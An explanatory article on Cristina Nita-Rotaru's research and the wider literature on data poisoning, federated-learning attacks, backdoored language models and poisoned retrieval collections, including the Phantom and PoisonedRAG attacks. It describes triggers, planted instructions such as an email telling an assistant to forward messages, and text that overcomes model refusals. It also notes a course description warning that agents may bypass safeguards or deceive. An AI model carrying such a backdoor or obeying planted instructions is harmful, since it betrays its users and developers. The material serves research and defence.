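# Cristina Nita-Rotaru on data poisoning and adversarial machine learning

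## Who Nita-Rotaru is and what she has said in public

Cristina Nita-Rotaru is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. She works on the security of networks and of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate on one job. For over a decade she has also studied how attackers corrupt machine learning. Much of that work concerns data poisoning, which means changing the data a system learns from or looks up so that its outputs serve the attacker.

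Judging from her public material, Nita-Rotaru thinks AI agents (language models that plan and act through software tools with little human supervision) offer real benefits but carry serious security risks. She warns that they may come to act outside meaningful human control, and she argues that protecting them will require both better-trained models and security measures in the surrounding software. Most of this material is technical papers written with co-authors. The rest, in her own name, consists of the slides from a 2025 talk, the description of a spring 2026 course and a handful of university web pages. As of December 2026, there appears to be no interview or news article in which she discusses AI.

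### Networks with liars in them

Four web pages titled *Cristina Nita-Rotaru* document her career: her faculty profile and biography at Northeastern University, her old page at Purdue University and her publication list. She grew up in Bucharest, studied at the Politehnica University there and took her doctorate at Johns Hopkins. At Purdue she founded the Dependable and Secure Distributed Systems Laboratory, and in 2006 she won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation. After moving to Northeastern, she became a founding member of its Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute. Northeastern's *Cybersecurity and Privacy at Khoury College of Computer Sciences* lists her as the institute's executive director. Alina Oprea notes in *Alina Oprea* that the two jointly run the Network and Distributed Systems Security Lab (NDS2). Oprea specializes in machine learning for security and co-wrote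 most of Nita-Rotaru's work on poisoning.

In her biography, Nita-Rotaru says her overarching goal is to build practical systems that are "robust to failures and attacks" within the limits of real machines and networks. The most important attacker in this work is often an insider. Passwords and encryption keep strangers out of a network but do little against a member who uses a valid key to lie. Nita-Rotaru wrote about the insider threat with Yair Amir in 2004, and her faculty profile still lists "insider-resilient systems" among her research interests.

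Such a system needs Byzantine resilience, the ability to keep working correctly when some participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Suppose four servers each keep a copy of a bank balance. When a customer's software queries them, three report 100 dollars and one falsely reports 900. If the software accepts only a figure that at least two servers report, it rejects the 900. This works because at most one server is reporting a false figure, so any two that agree must include one reporting the correct balance.

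Changing the balance is harder because the servers have to agree on the order of deposits and withdrawals, and the dishonest server can send contradictory messages to different servers or send nothing. Since one server may stay silent, the others cannot wait for four votes and must act on three. Any two groups of three servers out of the four share at least two members, and at least one of those two is honest. An honest server does not vote for two conflicting orders, so two such orders can never both get three votes.

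Three servers would not be enough to tolerate one that sends false messages. They would have to act on two votes, and two pairs of servers may share only one member, which may be the faulty one. In general, when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, tolerating *f* such faulty servers takes at least 3*f* + 1 servers, and each decision needs 2*f* + 1 votes. Two such sets of votes overlap in at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 servers, so at least one server in the overlap is not faulty.

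The protection requires four machines to do the work of one and to exchange many messages. Several of Nita-Rotaru's papers concern making it practical in difficult settings. Steward, a 2006 system she designed with Amir and others, brought Byzantine fault tolerance to networks that span long distances. Later projects dealt with wireless routing, with networks that keep delivering messages after an intrusion (2016), and with swarms of robots that accuse one another of misbehaviour and build a shared blocklist from the accusations (2023).

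### From lying servers to lying data

This work is closely related to her research on machine learning. The NDS2 Lab's project page, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists two 2011 papers that don't involve neural networks. They concern virtual coordinate systems, in which each computer estimates its position on the internet from delays that other computers report. A malicious participant can report false delays and distort everyone's estimates. In the frog-boiling attack, the false reports are so small and gradual that each one passes for ordinary variation. The page also lists a 2014 paper by Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors on attacks against sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text expresses a good or a bad opinion. Her best-known poisoning paper, a study of models that predict numbers, followed in 2018.

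Disagreement among the four servers is evidence that something is wrong, because honest servers hold identical copies. But honest training data disagree all the time, so a defender of a machine learning system cannot simply take a vote among the records. Two similar houses on one street sell for different prices, and a false price slipped in among them may not stand out.

The insider threat appears again, most clearly, in federated learning, where many participants train one model by sending model updates while keeping their data. Every participant is an insider by design, and any of them can send a corrupted update. Nita-Rotaru still works on this problem. Her entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, includes two papers on it from 2025, one about attacks when participants train together without a central server and one about a defence that dilutes the poison.

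### The vocabulary of attack

Security researchers begin from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, it is unclear what calling a system secure means, since a defence that stops an outsider may do nothing against an employee. Nita-Rotaru (2025) gives an example in her talk slides, *Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The attacker controls a single document in a collection that a chatbot consults, and wants the chatbot to refuse to answer, produce hate speech or leak the text it is working from.

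That example involves a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. The system behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the fault. Poisoning can create a backdoor, but other poisoning attacks have no trigger and make a model worse, or wrong in a way that suits the attacker.

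Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, while evasion alters only the input to a finished model. An attacker can poison a spam filter by slipping mislabelled messages into its training data, which may harm every user until the filter's owners clean the data and retrain it. Misspelling a few words in an advertisement to get it past the filter is evasion, and leaves the filter unchanged. Poisoning requires access to the data, often well in advance. Evasion doesn't, but the attacker has to find a weakness the model already has. A backdoor attack combines elements of both, since the attacker first plants a weakness and later exploits it with an altered input.

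In 2019 Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors also published a study of evasion attacks on networks that predict steering angles for self-driving cars, and a study of why evasion and poisoning attacks built against one model often work on another. The NDS2 Lab project page also lists privacy attacks, in which the attacker tries to infer private information about the training data.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program called a retriever picks the few documents in a collection that seem most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from material newer or more specialised than anything in its training data. But anyone who can add a document to the collection has a chance of getting their text into the model's input.

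Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. Nita-Rotaru separates two cases in her slides. A malicious user can type the instruction directly, to make the system abandon its assigned task or reveal its original instructions. In the indirect case, the attacker plants the instruction in data that the system will later retrieve, which lets the attacker target other people's systems remotely. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might open an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and follow it.

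Indirect prompt injection overlaps with the poisoning of a document collection. Planting a document that gives the model an order is both, while planting one that only states a false fact is poisoning alone. Writers distinguish the two differently. Northeastern University's *AI expected to magnify challenges posed by cybersecurity field experts say* covers a report that uses "poisoning" only for attacks on a model's training data or algorithms, and "abuse" for the corruption of legitimate sources such as web pages.

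### The 2025 talk

Nita-Rotaru gave the talk in the second half of 2025, apparently at the University of Connecticut, judging by the file name. Most of the slides present SAGA and ACE, two security designs for AI agents that she developed with colleagues. In the rest, she describes the problem more broadly than she usually does in her papers on poisoning.

Nita-Rotaru says she is concerned that agents can change in unpredictable ways, interact with one another and "operate beyond meaningful human control." Her aims are that users oversee their agents from creation to removal, that agents deal only with agents they can trust, that someone can stop a rogue agent, and that there are boundaries and accountability. She lists these under a heading about limiting the impact of malicious agents. This is also the approach in the Byzantine work, where the designer assumes that some participants will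 turn out bad and asks how much damage they can do.

She says an attacker might create rogue agents, take over legitimate ones, have agents copy themselves, or mount a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A Sybil attack is the natural way around a voting scheme. The rule of 3*f* + 1 servers fails if a liar can register six more servers under invented names and so control seven of ten. When software can easily start new agents, security requires knowing which person is behind each one.

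Nita-Rotaru compares model-level and system-level defences. Model-level defences retrain the language model to resist malicious instructions. She calls them the first line of defence, but notes that retraining is expensive and that strong attackers can still get past it. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can access and what can access it. They work with any model and rest on established security principles, but they slow performance. Either kind may make the system less useful. She concludes that both are necessary and notes that very few solutions so far are at the system level.

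That last remark deserves some caution, because her examples do not show the imbalance she describes. The same slide names five system-level defences, one of them from her own group, and only four model-level ones. She also has a stake in the claim, since her group builds system-level defences. But the case for combining the two does not depend on how many of each exist. If strong attackers can sometimes defeat a retrained model, something outside the model has to limit the damage when they do.

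### The course description

The most direct statement about AI risk to appear under Nita-Rotaru's name is on the public page for *Security of Agentic AI Systems*, her spring 2026 graduate course at Northeastern University. The page carries her copyright notice, and its description of the subject does not rely on the results of any particular paper. It says that agentic systems have "significant potential advantages" but also introduce systemic risks, and that misaligned or poorly defined objectives can lead agents to "take unsafe shortcuts, bypass safeguards, or behave deceptively." It calls the security, reliability and alignment of agents a critical priority as they spread into real applications.

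Alignment here means roughly what Nita-Rotaru's slides describe, the process of building human values and goals into a language model so that it is helpful, safe and reliable. Many researchers treat it as a separate field from security. Security problems involve an attacker, but an agent can deceive its user without one, because someone specified its goal badly. The course description puts both under one heading without giving a reason.

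Her background suggests a reason, though she does not state it herself. A Byzantine participant is one that behaves arbitrarily, whatever the cause. The four servers outvote one that gives false answers, whether a criminal has taken it over or a programming error has scrambled its memory. A designer used to thinking this way would see little reason to distinguish a hijacked agent from a badly instructed one when deciding what either should be allowed to access.

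The course is more conventional than the opening of its description suggests. Students study how people build agentic systems, read recent papers on attacks and defences from security and machine learning conferences, and carry out a research project worth 40 per cent of the grade. Nita-Rotaru does not put a probability on any outcome, say which threat is most serious, or predict when agents might escape control in either the course description or the talk.

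Other statements are collective rather than personal, though she presumably agrees with them. Northeastern University's *Security of LLM Agents* describes a project that she and Oprea lead with a postdoctoral researcher and four students. It points out that agents already work in health care, finance and cybersecurity, often with access to a user's email, calendar, photos and location. The dangers it lists include prompt injection, hijacking, the spread of malware and data leaks. The website *SAGA*, which presents the wider research programme without naming individual authors, calls building safer AI "a long-term, technical effort."

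Claims in the papers need the same care. Nita-Rotaru is an author of five of the nine publications on the NDS2 Lab project page, and Oprea of six. Two of the papers with "poisoning" in their titles do not list Nita-Rotaru as an author. Phantom, the study behind her example of the single planted document, has eight authors. Everyone named on a joint paper shares responsibility for its experiments and findings, but any one of them may have written a sentence in its introduction about the future of AI. Such claims are best credited to "she and her co-authors", and the talk and the course description are stronger evidence of what she herself thinks. Even the talk is partly a group product, since its closing slide credits a team of nine, including her.

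## Attacks on the data a model learns from

Nita-Rotaru's 2018 poisoning study concerns linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of other numbers, such as its floor area and age. She and her co-authors later studied federated learning, and other researchers have shown that poisoning also works on large language models. These attacks require very different levels of access, and much of the disagreement over the danger of poisoning is about that access.

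### False records in a regression

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues consider an attacker who can add records to the training data but cannot change or delete anyone else's. Every false value has to stay within the range of the real data, so the attacker cannot add a house priced at a trillion dollars. In the strongest version of this attack, they know the training data, the learning method and the fitted model. In a weaker version, they know only the method and the variables it uses, and have to collect a similar dataset.

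The false records make up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training set. The authors say higher shares would be unrealistic because an attacker can control only a small fraction of the participants in, for example, a crowdsourced project. But they argue that poisoning is getting easier because developers now keep retraining models on new data from outside. Security companies, for instance, learn about new threats from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit material.

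The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose *D*ₚ to maximise *W*(*D*′, θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *D*ₚ, θ)

Here *D* is the clean training data, *D*ₚ the set of false records, θ the model's weights and *L* its training error. *W* is the model's error on some clean data *D*′. The attacker wants *W* to be as large as possible, knowing that the owner will fit the model as well as possible to the whole training set, false records included.

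The attacker starts from copies of real records and moves each outcome to the opposite end of the range, so that a cheap house becomes an expensive one. The attacker then computes which small shift in each false record would raise *W* fastest. This requires knowing how the fitted weights change when one record moves. The gradient of *L* is zero at the best fit, and requiring it to stay zero as the record moves gives linear equations for the change in the weights. The attacker makes the shifts, refits the model and repeats until *W* stops rising.

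Earlier attacks on classifiers, which sort things into categories, kept each false record's label fixed during this process. In regression the outcome is a number, so the attacker can adjust it along with the rest of the record. The resulting attack caused up to 6.83 times the error of one adapted from the earlier work. Jagielski and colleagues also built an attack that needs only rough statistics about the data and the ability to query the model. It runs in a fraction of a second, while the full attack takes minutes, but it is usually somewhat less effective.

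They tested the attacks on records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, loans from the Lending Club platform and house sales, using 1,400 records from each. In the worst case, poisoning multiplied the model's mean squared error by 155.7. Attacks built on a substitute dataset mostly did about as much damage as those built on the real one, so keeping the training data secret offers little protection.

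In the warfarin results, 20 per cent poison changed the dose recommended by one common type of regression by at least 93 per cent for three-quarters of patients, and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth. (The paper's text calls these figures averages, but its table shows that they are thresholds.) With 8 per cent poison, the dose changed by about 75 per cent or more for half of the patients. These are changes in a model's predictions on old records, and a doctor would probably question a dose several times the usual one, but software that set doses automatically would not have that check.

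### The TRIM defence

The same paper proposes a defence called TRIM. It fits the model to the subset of records with the smallest errors, in the hope that the false ones will be left over. If *n* of the *N* records are clean, TRIM tries to solve this problem:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ, θ) − *y*ᵢ)² + λΩ(*w*) over both θ and *I*, where the sum runs over the records *i* in *I*, and *I* contains exactly *n* of the *N* records

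The squared term is the gap between the prediction *f*(*x*ᵢ, θ) and the recorded outcome *y*ᵢ. The term λΩ(*w*) is an optional penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary least squares.

Suppose five points lie on the line *y* = 2*x*, with *x* running from 1 to 5, and an attacker adds a sixth at (6, 0). Ordinary least squares then gives a slope of about 0.29 instead of 2. The false point has the largest error, 5.7, compared with 4.6 for the original point (5, 10), and dropping it restores the slope to 2.

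TRIM starts by fitting the model to a random subset of *n* records rather than to all *N*. It then measures the error of every record, keeps the *n* records with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats until the total error stops falling. This procedure always ends, and in the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

TRIM can settle on the wrong line. If the random subset in the example leaves out (5, 10), the line through the remaining points has a slope of about −0.27. The point (5, 10) then has the largest error, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops. Starting without (4, 8) leads to the same wrong line, while starting without (2, 4), (3, 6) or the false point leads to the correct slope of 2. A defender can reduce this risk by running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the fit with the smallest error. In this example, the mean squared error is about 7.8 for the wrong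 line and 0 for the right one.

TRIM also requires the defender to specify how many records are false, which is rarely known. A wrong guess can leave false records in the data or remove clean but unusual ones. Clean records must also outnumber false ones, or the records that agree best may be the attacker's. False records close to the true line survive trimming, but they do little harm.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses the false records. With one false record for every five clean ones, the best solution to the trimming problem fits at least 80 per cent of the clean records well. In ordinary least squares, its error on those records is at most 1.25 times the error of a model trained on clean data alone. But the guarantee applies only to the best solution, which TRIM may not find.

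In the experiments, TRIM's error was within 1 per cent of the clean model's, or lower. Older methods designed for accidental outliers sometimes did worse than no defence at all, because the false records resembled real ones. These are strong results, but the attack in the tests was designed against a model without TRIM, and an attacker who expected trimming might place the false records differently. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger later introduced an attack that requires no inside knowledge of the model. They reported that their defence worked against both this attack and earlier ones on 26 datasets.

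### Blocking honest participants

An attacker can also harm a model just by discarding messages, without adding anything false. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022), which Nita-Rotaru co-wrote, studies this kind of attack. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a few participants and averages the updates they send back. An attacker who controls a router or can jam a wireless connection can stop chosen updates from arriving. The attacker aims to make the model fail for one group while it works normally for everyone else. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government might use this to degrade a word-prediction model for a minority language.

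The attacker first has to find out which participants hold data about that group. Anyone can join the training, so the attacker joins too, receives the shared model each round and tests it on examples from the target group, *T*. The score for round *t* is the amount by which the model's error ℓ on those examples fell:

*L*ₜ = ℓ(*f*ₜ₋₁, *T*) − ℓ(*f*ₜ, *T*)

Encryption hides the contents of each update but not who sent it. The attacker therefore gives the round's score to everyone who took part, and averages each participant's scores over many rounds. Participants who hold the relevant data gradually move to the top of the ranking. In one test, 15 of 60 participants held such data and the server chose ten participants per round. After 30 rounds, the attacker's list of 15 suspects included, on average, ten of the 15 who held the data.

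The paper's main result is for a model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Blocking five participants cut its accuracy on one category from 87 to 17 per cent with unencrypted traffic, which the authors do not expect in practice, and to 22 per cent with encrypted traffic. Accuracy over all the categories fell only from 96 to 92 per cent, so an owner who watched the overall figure could easily miss the attack.

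The attack's effect depends heavily on which participants are blocked. In another encrypted test on the same data, blocking five chosen participants cut accuracy on one category from 53 to 6 per cent, while blocking five at random did no harm. The attack is much weaker on easier tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where blocking ten participants lowered accuracy on the digit 1 only from 96 to 94 per cent.

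When the attacker also controlled five participants who sent corrupted updates, accuracy on the encyclopedia category fell to zero. Clipping, a standard remedy for corrupted updates, scales down any update above a set size, but it cannot recover updates that never arrived.

In the proposed defence, the server uses the attacker's own method to work out which participants help most with the threatened group, then doubles their chance of selection. The server usually has better information than the attacker, because it sees each update separately. On the encyclopedia task, the defence raised accuracy under the encrypted attack from 22 to 97 per cent, above the original 87. Combined with clipping, it gave 95 per cent accuracy even when the attacker both blocked and corrupted updates.

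The server can do this only with examples from the threatened group, so its owner must already have some idea of whom an attacker might target. Privacy technology that shows the server only the combined update also removes the server's advantage, and the defence then worked less well on handwritten digits. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024), a doctoral thesis with Nita-Rotaru on its committee, includes network interference among "unusual attack vectors". Such interference requires a position on the network that most people who could post a false record do not have.

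### Corrupt neighbours

Some federated learning systems have no server. Each participant trains a personal model and averages it with updates from a few neighbours, so a corrupted update has to spread from one participant to the next. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues including Nita-Rotaru (2023) tested whether a backdoor could spread this way. Their attacker fully controls a few participants, plants the trigger in half of their training images and multiplies their updates by ten. In an open network, an attacker can gain this control through a Sybil attack.

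Three malicious participants out of 60 were enough to make the backdoor work. The attacker's position in the network mattered mainly early in training. When the models had reached 90 to 93 per cent accuracy on clean images, attackers in well-connected positions were generally about twice as successful as attackers in random ones. By 97 per cent, the backdoor worked almost regardless of position. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable, because an attacker who takes over a hub reaches many neighbours.

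Discarding the most extreme updates, a common way to achieve Byzantine resilience, did not stop the attack. Clipping every update to the same maximum size did not work well either, because a tight limit slowed honest learning and a loose one let the backdoor through. Syros and colleagues therefore used two limits, a tight one for neighbours' updates and one ten times looser for a participant's own. After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was zero and accuracy on clean images was 96 per cent. The defence relies on each participant being able to trust its own updates. The experiments used small image-recognition models, so they are limited evidence of how the method would work on large language models.

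### Poisoned language models

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

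About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. At 0.1 per cent, a figure from earlier research, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. According to the paper, larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

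The attacker only needs to get the documents into the training data, which is less access than any of the attacks on federated learning require. But gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the largest model in the study was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, though the rate varied. Separately, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, to make models obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But that attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, for instance through a job at a contractor that supplies it.

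Filtering the data may not help. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data with harmless-looking text. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but a second model trained on the rest still picked up the preference. The method is unrelated to Phantom, a paper Nita-Rotaru co-wrote about an attack on retrieved documents.

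None of the 11 defences Draganov and colleagues tried reliably stopped this attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56 per cent of test questions even after another model, given a full description of the attack, had filtered the training data. Rewriting every answer lowered the figure only to 44 per cent. Questioning the trained model directly often revealed that something was wrong, but was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. In addition to filtering, the researchers recommend checking where data come from and auditing models after training.

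This attack needs far more access than the 250-document one. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The two attacks may differ because ordinary text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so clean examples do little to counteract what the model has learned about it, while the rest of the data can counteract a general preference.

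Developers also build on datasets and models from outside. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Giorgio Severi, apparently the lead author of the traffic-blocking study, co-wrote the report. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. This attack requires access to the model but no poisoned data. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits.

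### Is the danger overestimated?

Some researchers think the literature makes poisoning look more dangerous than it is. One reason is that the damage depends heavily on the data, so a dramatic result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. In the regression study, attacks with 20 per cent poison raised one model's mean squared error to 0.369 on house prices but only to 0.038 on loans. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Fnu Suya and colleagues explained such differences theoretically for simple classifiers. They found that even the best possible attack does limited harm when the categories are far apart, each category has little internal variation, and the attacker can use only a narrow range of values.

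The other reason is that few attackers have enough access to the training data. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and colleagues call for more realistic assumptions about attackers and for attacks that work at larger scale. Oprea, one of Nita-Rotaru's collaborators, co-wrote the survey, and its criticism applies to some of Nita-Rotaru's joint work too. Few attackers could supply a fifth of a hospital's training records, and poisoning the data would be harder still if the hospital checked who submitted each record.

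These objections are most convincing for attacks meant to make a model worse overall, which usually need a large share of the data and tend to show up in ordinary tests. They are weaker for backdoors, which can need very little data and stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. The 250-document result gives developers much less reason to feel protected by the size of their training sets, at least for the model sizes in that study. It is less clear how often such a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training.

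## Attacks on the documents a chatbot looks up

In 2024 Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors showed that a single document planted in the collection a chatbot consults can change its answers. It is much less clear how often this would work on a real product, because the result depends heavily on how the system ranks documents and what else is in the collection.

### How a document reaches the model

A RAG system cuts its documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. When a user asks a question, the retriever turns the question into a vector too and scores every passage by how similar the two vectors are. The highest-scoring passages, often the top five, go to the language model.

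Designers commonly measure similarity with either the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions matter:

cosine similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector, *p* is the passage's, and *q* · *p* is their dot product. Suppose the question is (1, 0), an honest passage is (2, 1) and a planted one is (3, 4). The planted passage ranks first by dot product (3 to 2), but the honest one ranks first by cosine similarity (about 0.89 to 0.6). If a retriever gives all its passages vectors of the same length, both measures rank them the same way.

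Planting a document usually takes less access than corrupting training data. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) list several ways to plant a document, such as editing Wikipedia, putting up a website or, for a company's private collection, being an employee. They cite an earlier estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for someone to train a model on the planted text, which was necessary with the 250 poisoned training documents described earlier. But a planted document does nothing unless the retriever picks it, and it stops working once someone deletes it.

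### Phantom

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, consider an attacker who wants to control a chatbot's answers about one subject, such as a company or a celebrity. The trigger is the subject's name, which users type on their own, so the attacker doesn't have to alter their questions. The attacker gets one document into the collection, perhaps by sending a spam email to someone whose chatbot searches the files on their computer. The attacker doesn't need to know what else the collection contains. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker has copies of the retriever and the language model.

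The attack has two stages. First, the attacker constructs text whose vector is close to those of questions containing the trigger and far from those of the same questions without it, so that the retriever should pick the document only when the trigger appears. Repeating the trigger many times does not work, and documents made that way never reached the top five in the tests. Second, the attacker adds an instruction for the language model. If the model's safety training would make it refuse, the attacker also adds text, found by a computer search, that overcomes the refusal. The whole planted passage must be short enough that the system does not split it.

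Some words don't work as triggers because adding them to a question changes its vector too little. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words and counted a word as usable if the attack on the retriever succeeded more than once. Only about half passed this lenient test.

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million passages with about a million real search questions, and the open retriever Contriever. The researchers tried each trigger on 25 questions that already contained it and averaged the results of three runs. Most of the language models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

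| Attacker's goal | Language model | Attack success rate | Rate without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Gemma 2B and 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B | 67–100% | 7–57% |
| Express hatred of the subject | Gemma 2B and 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B | 80–96% | 0% |
| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | 52% | not given |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 28% | not given |
| Send an email nobody asked for | Llama 3 8B | 64% | not given |
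| Refuse to answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51–68% | not given |
| Refuse to answer | GPT-4 | 11–25% | not given |

The refusal figures need careful reading because these models often refused even without an attack. Gemma 7B declined to answer 57 per cent of the questions about Spotify without an attack and 67 per cent with one, a small difference. Vicuna's refusals on the same subject rose from 16 to 100 per cent. The hostile opinions are clearer evidence of the attack's effect, since none appeared without it, though most users would notice some of them. Llama 3, for example, tended to say that it hated the subject before answering the question.

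For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the attacker had no access to the language model's internals but still knew the retriever. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resisted better because of its stronger safety training. They do not report how often either model refused without an attack, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's refusal rate of 11 to 25 per cent was due to the planted document.

Knowing the retriever seems to matter much more than knowing the collection. A document made for Contriever reached the top five only 16 per cent of the time on a close variant of that retriever, and never on two other retrievers. A document made using MS MARCO reached the top five every time in a different collection.

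Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on the user's computer. They kept the default settings, including a compressed version of the Mistral 7B model, and did not know which retriever the program used. In one test they added a file to the program's default collection of gaming articles, and the chatbot became hostile about the Xbox. In the other, the collection held about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and questions containing the word "credit" made the chatbot print the emails it had retrieved. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack.

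These tests show that Phantom can work on a real product, but the evidence is a few screenshots with no success rate. The result is also a little surprising, because Phantom's documents mostly failed when moved from Contriever to other retrievers, and Chat with RTX uses the public retriever UAE-Large-V1 by default, according to Zou and colleagues. Printing someone's emails on their own screen does not leak them to anyone else. The danger is greater when the model can also send messages, as in the email test on Llama 3.

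PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, targets chosen questions instead of a trigger. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and plants five texts that rank highly for the question and support the answer. In a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, this worked for 97 per cent of the chosen questions, even though the attacker did not know the retriever. PoisonedRAG therefore needs less inside knowledge than Phantom, but the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

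### An independent test

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks under the same conditions. The standard system retrieved passages using Contriever and cosine similarity, then gave the top five to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Phantom was tested only as a way to cause refusals, on 100 questions per dataset that the system did not refuse when not under attack. Its success rate was zero on all 15 datasets.

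The researchers suspected the similarity measure and repeated the test with dot products. Phantom's success rate rose from 0 to 97 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and was also 97 per cent on two other datasets. With cosine similarity, the retriever had picked none of the planted texts, so none reached the language model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dot product gives an attacker more freedom because it does not correct for a vector's length. The planted passage (3, 4) in the earlier example benefits in the same way.

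This does not explain Phantom's results on the expanded versions of Natural Questions, where it scored zero with dot products as well. Zhang and colleagues made these versions by adding 5 or 30 generated texts for each tested question. Each added text supported the correct answer and began with a copy of the question, which made it rank very highly. Five such texts can fill the top five places. Phantom's texts have to match every question that contains the trigger, so they can't match any one question as closely.

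Few real collections contain five correct answers that each begin with the user's exact words. The zeros on the expanded datasets are therefore weak evidence about ordinary collections, though they suggest that a subject is harder to poison when many good documents cover it.

The 97 per cent is not a fair estimate for ordinary systems either, and it does not appear to measure an attack with a single document. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score for retrieval, which combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted with the share of planted texts that were retrieved. With one planted text and five retrieved passages, the score can be at most 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or about 0.33. Phantom scored between 0.95 and 1 with dot products, so the researchers must have planted about five texts, which made up nearly all the retrieved passages.

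Refusals are also easy to miscount. With a different retriever, ANCE, 35 per cent of the answers on Natural Questions counted as successful Phantom attacks, although the F1 score was zero. The planted texts can't have caused those refusals, which probably happened because the system couldn't find an answer.

The main lesson for deployed systems is that whether Phantom works at all can depend on a setting the attacker may not be able to see. But using cosine similarity does not make a system safe. PoisonedRAG succeeded about 62 per cent of the time on Natural Questions with either similarity measure, and a cruder attack that planted direct instructions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Phantom might also do better if an attacker designed its text for cosine similarity from the start.

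Other practical details weaken many published attacks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that real systems split long documents at places the attacker can't predict, which may cut a planted text in two. Users also word the same question differently, and even a slight change could halve an attack's success. Rewording should affect Phantom less because the attack needs only the trigger, but it still depends on the passage staying whole.

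Hu and colleagues then trained a language model to write planted texts that survive splitting and rewording. The attacker needs no access to the target system beyond getting a document into it. Under realistic conditions, the new attack was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing false answers, and up to six times as effective at biasing opinions. The weaknesses of older attacks therefore don't reliably protect these systems.

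### Products in use

There is little public evidence about current products, partly because academic researchers often avoid attacking live services. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested its attack only on systems built for the study from public datasets, and submitted no poisoned documents to search engines or commercial products.

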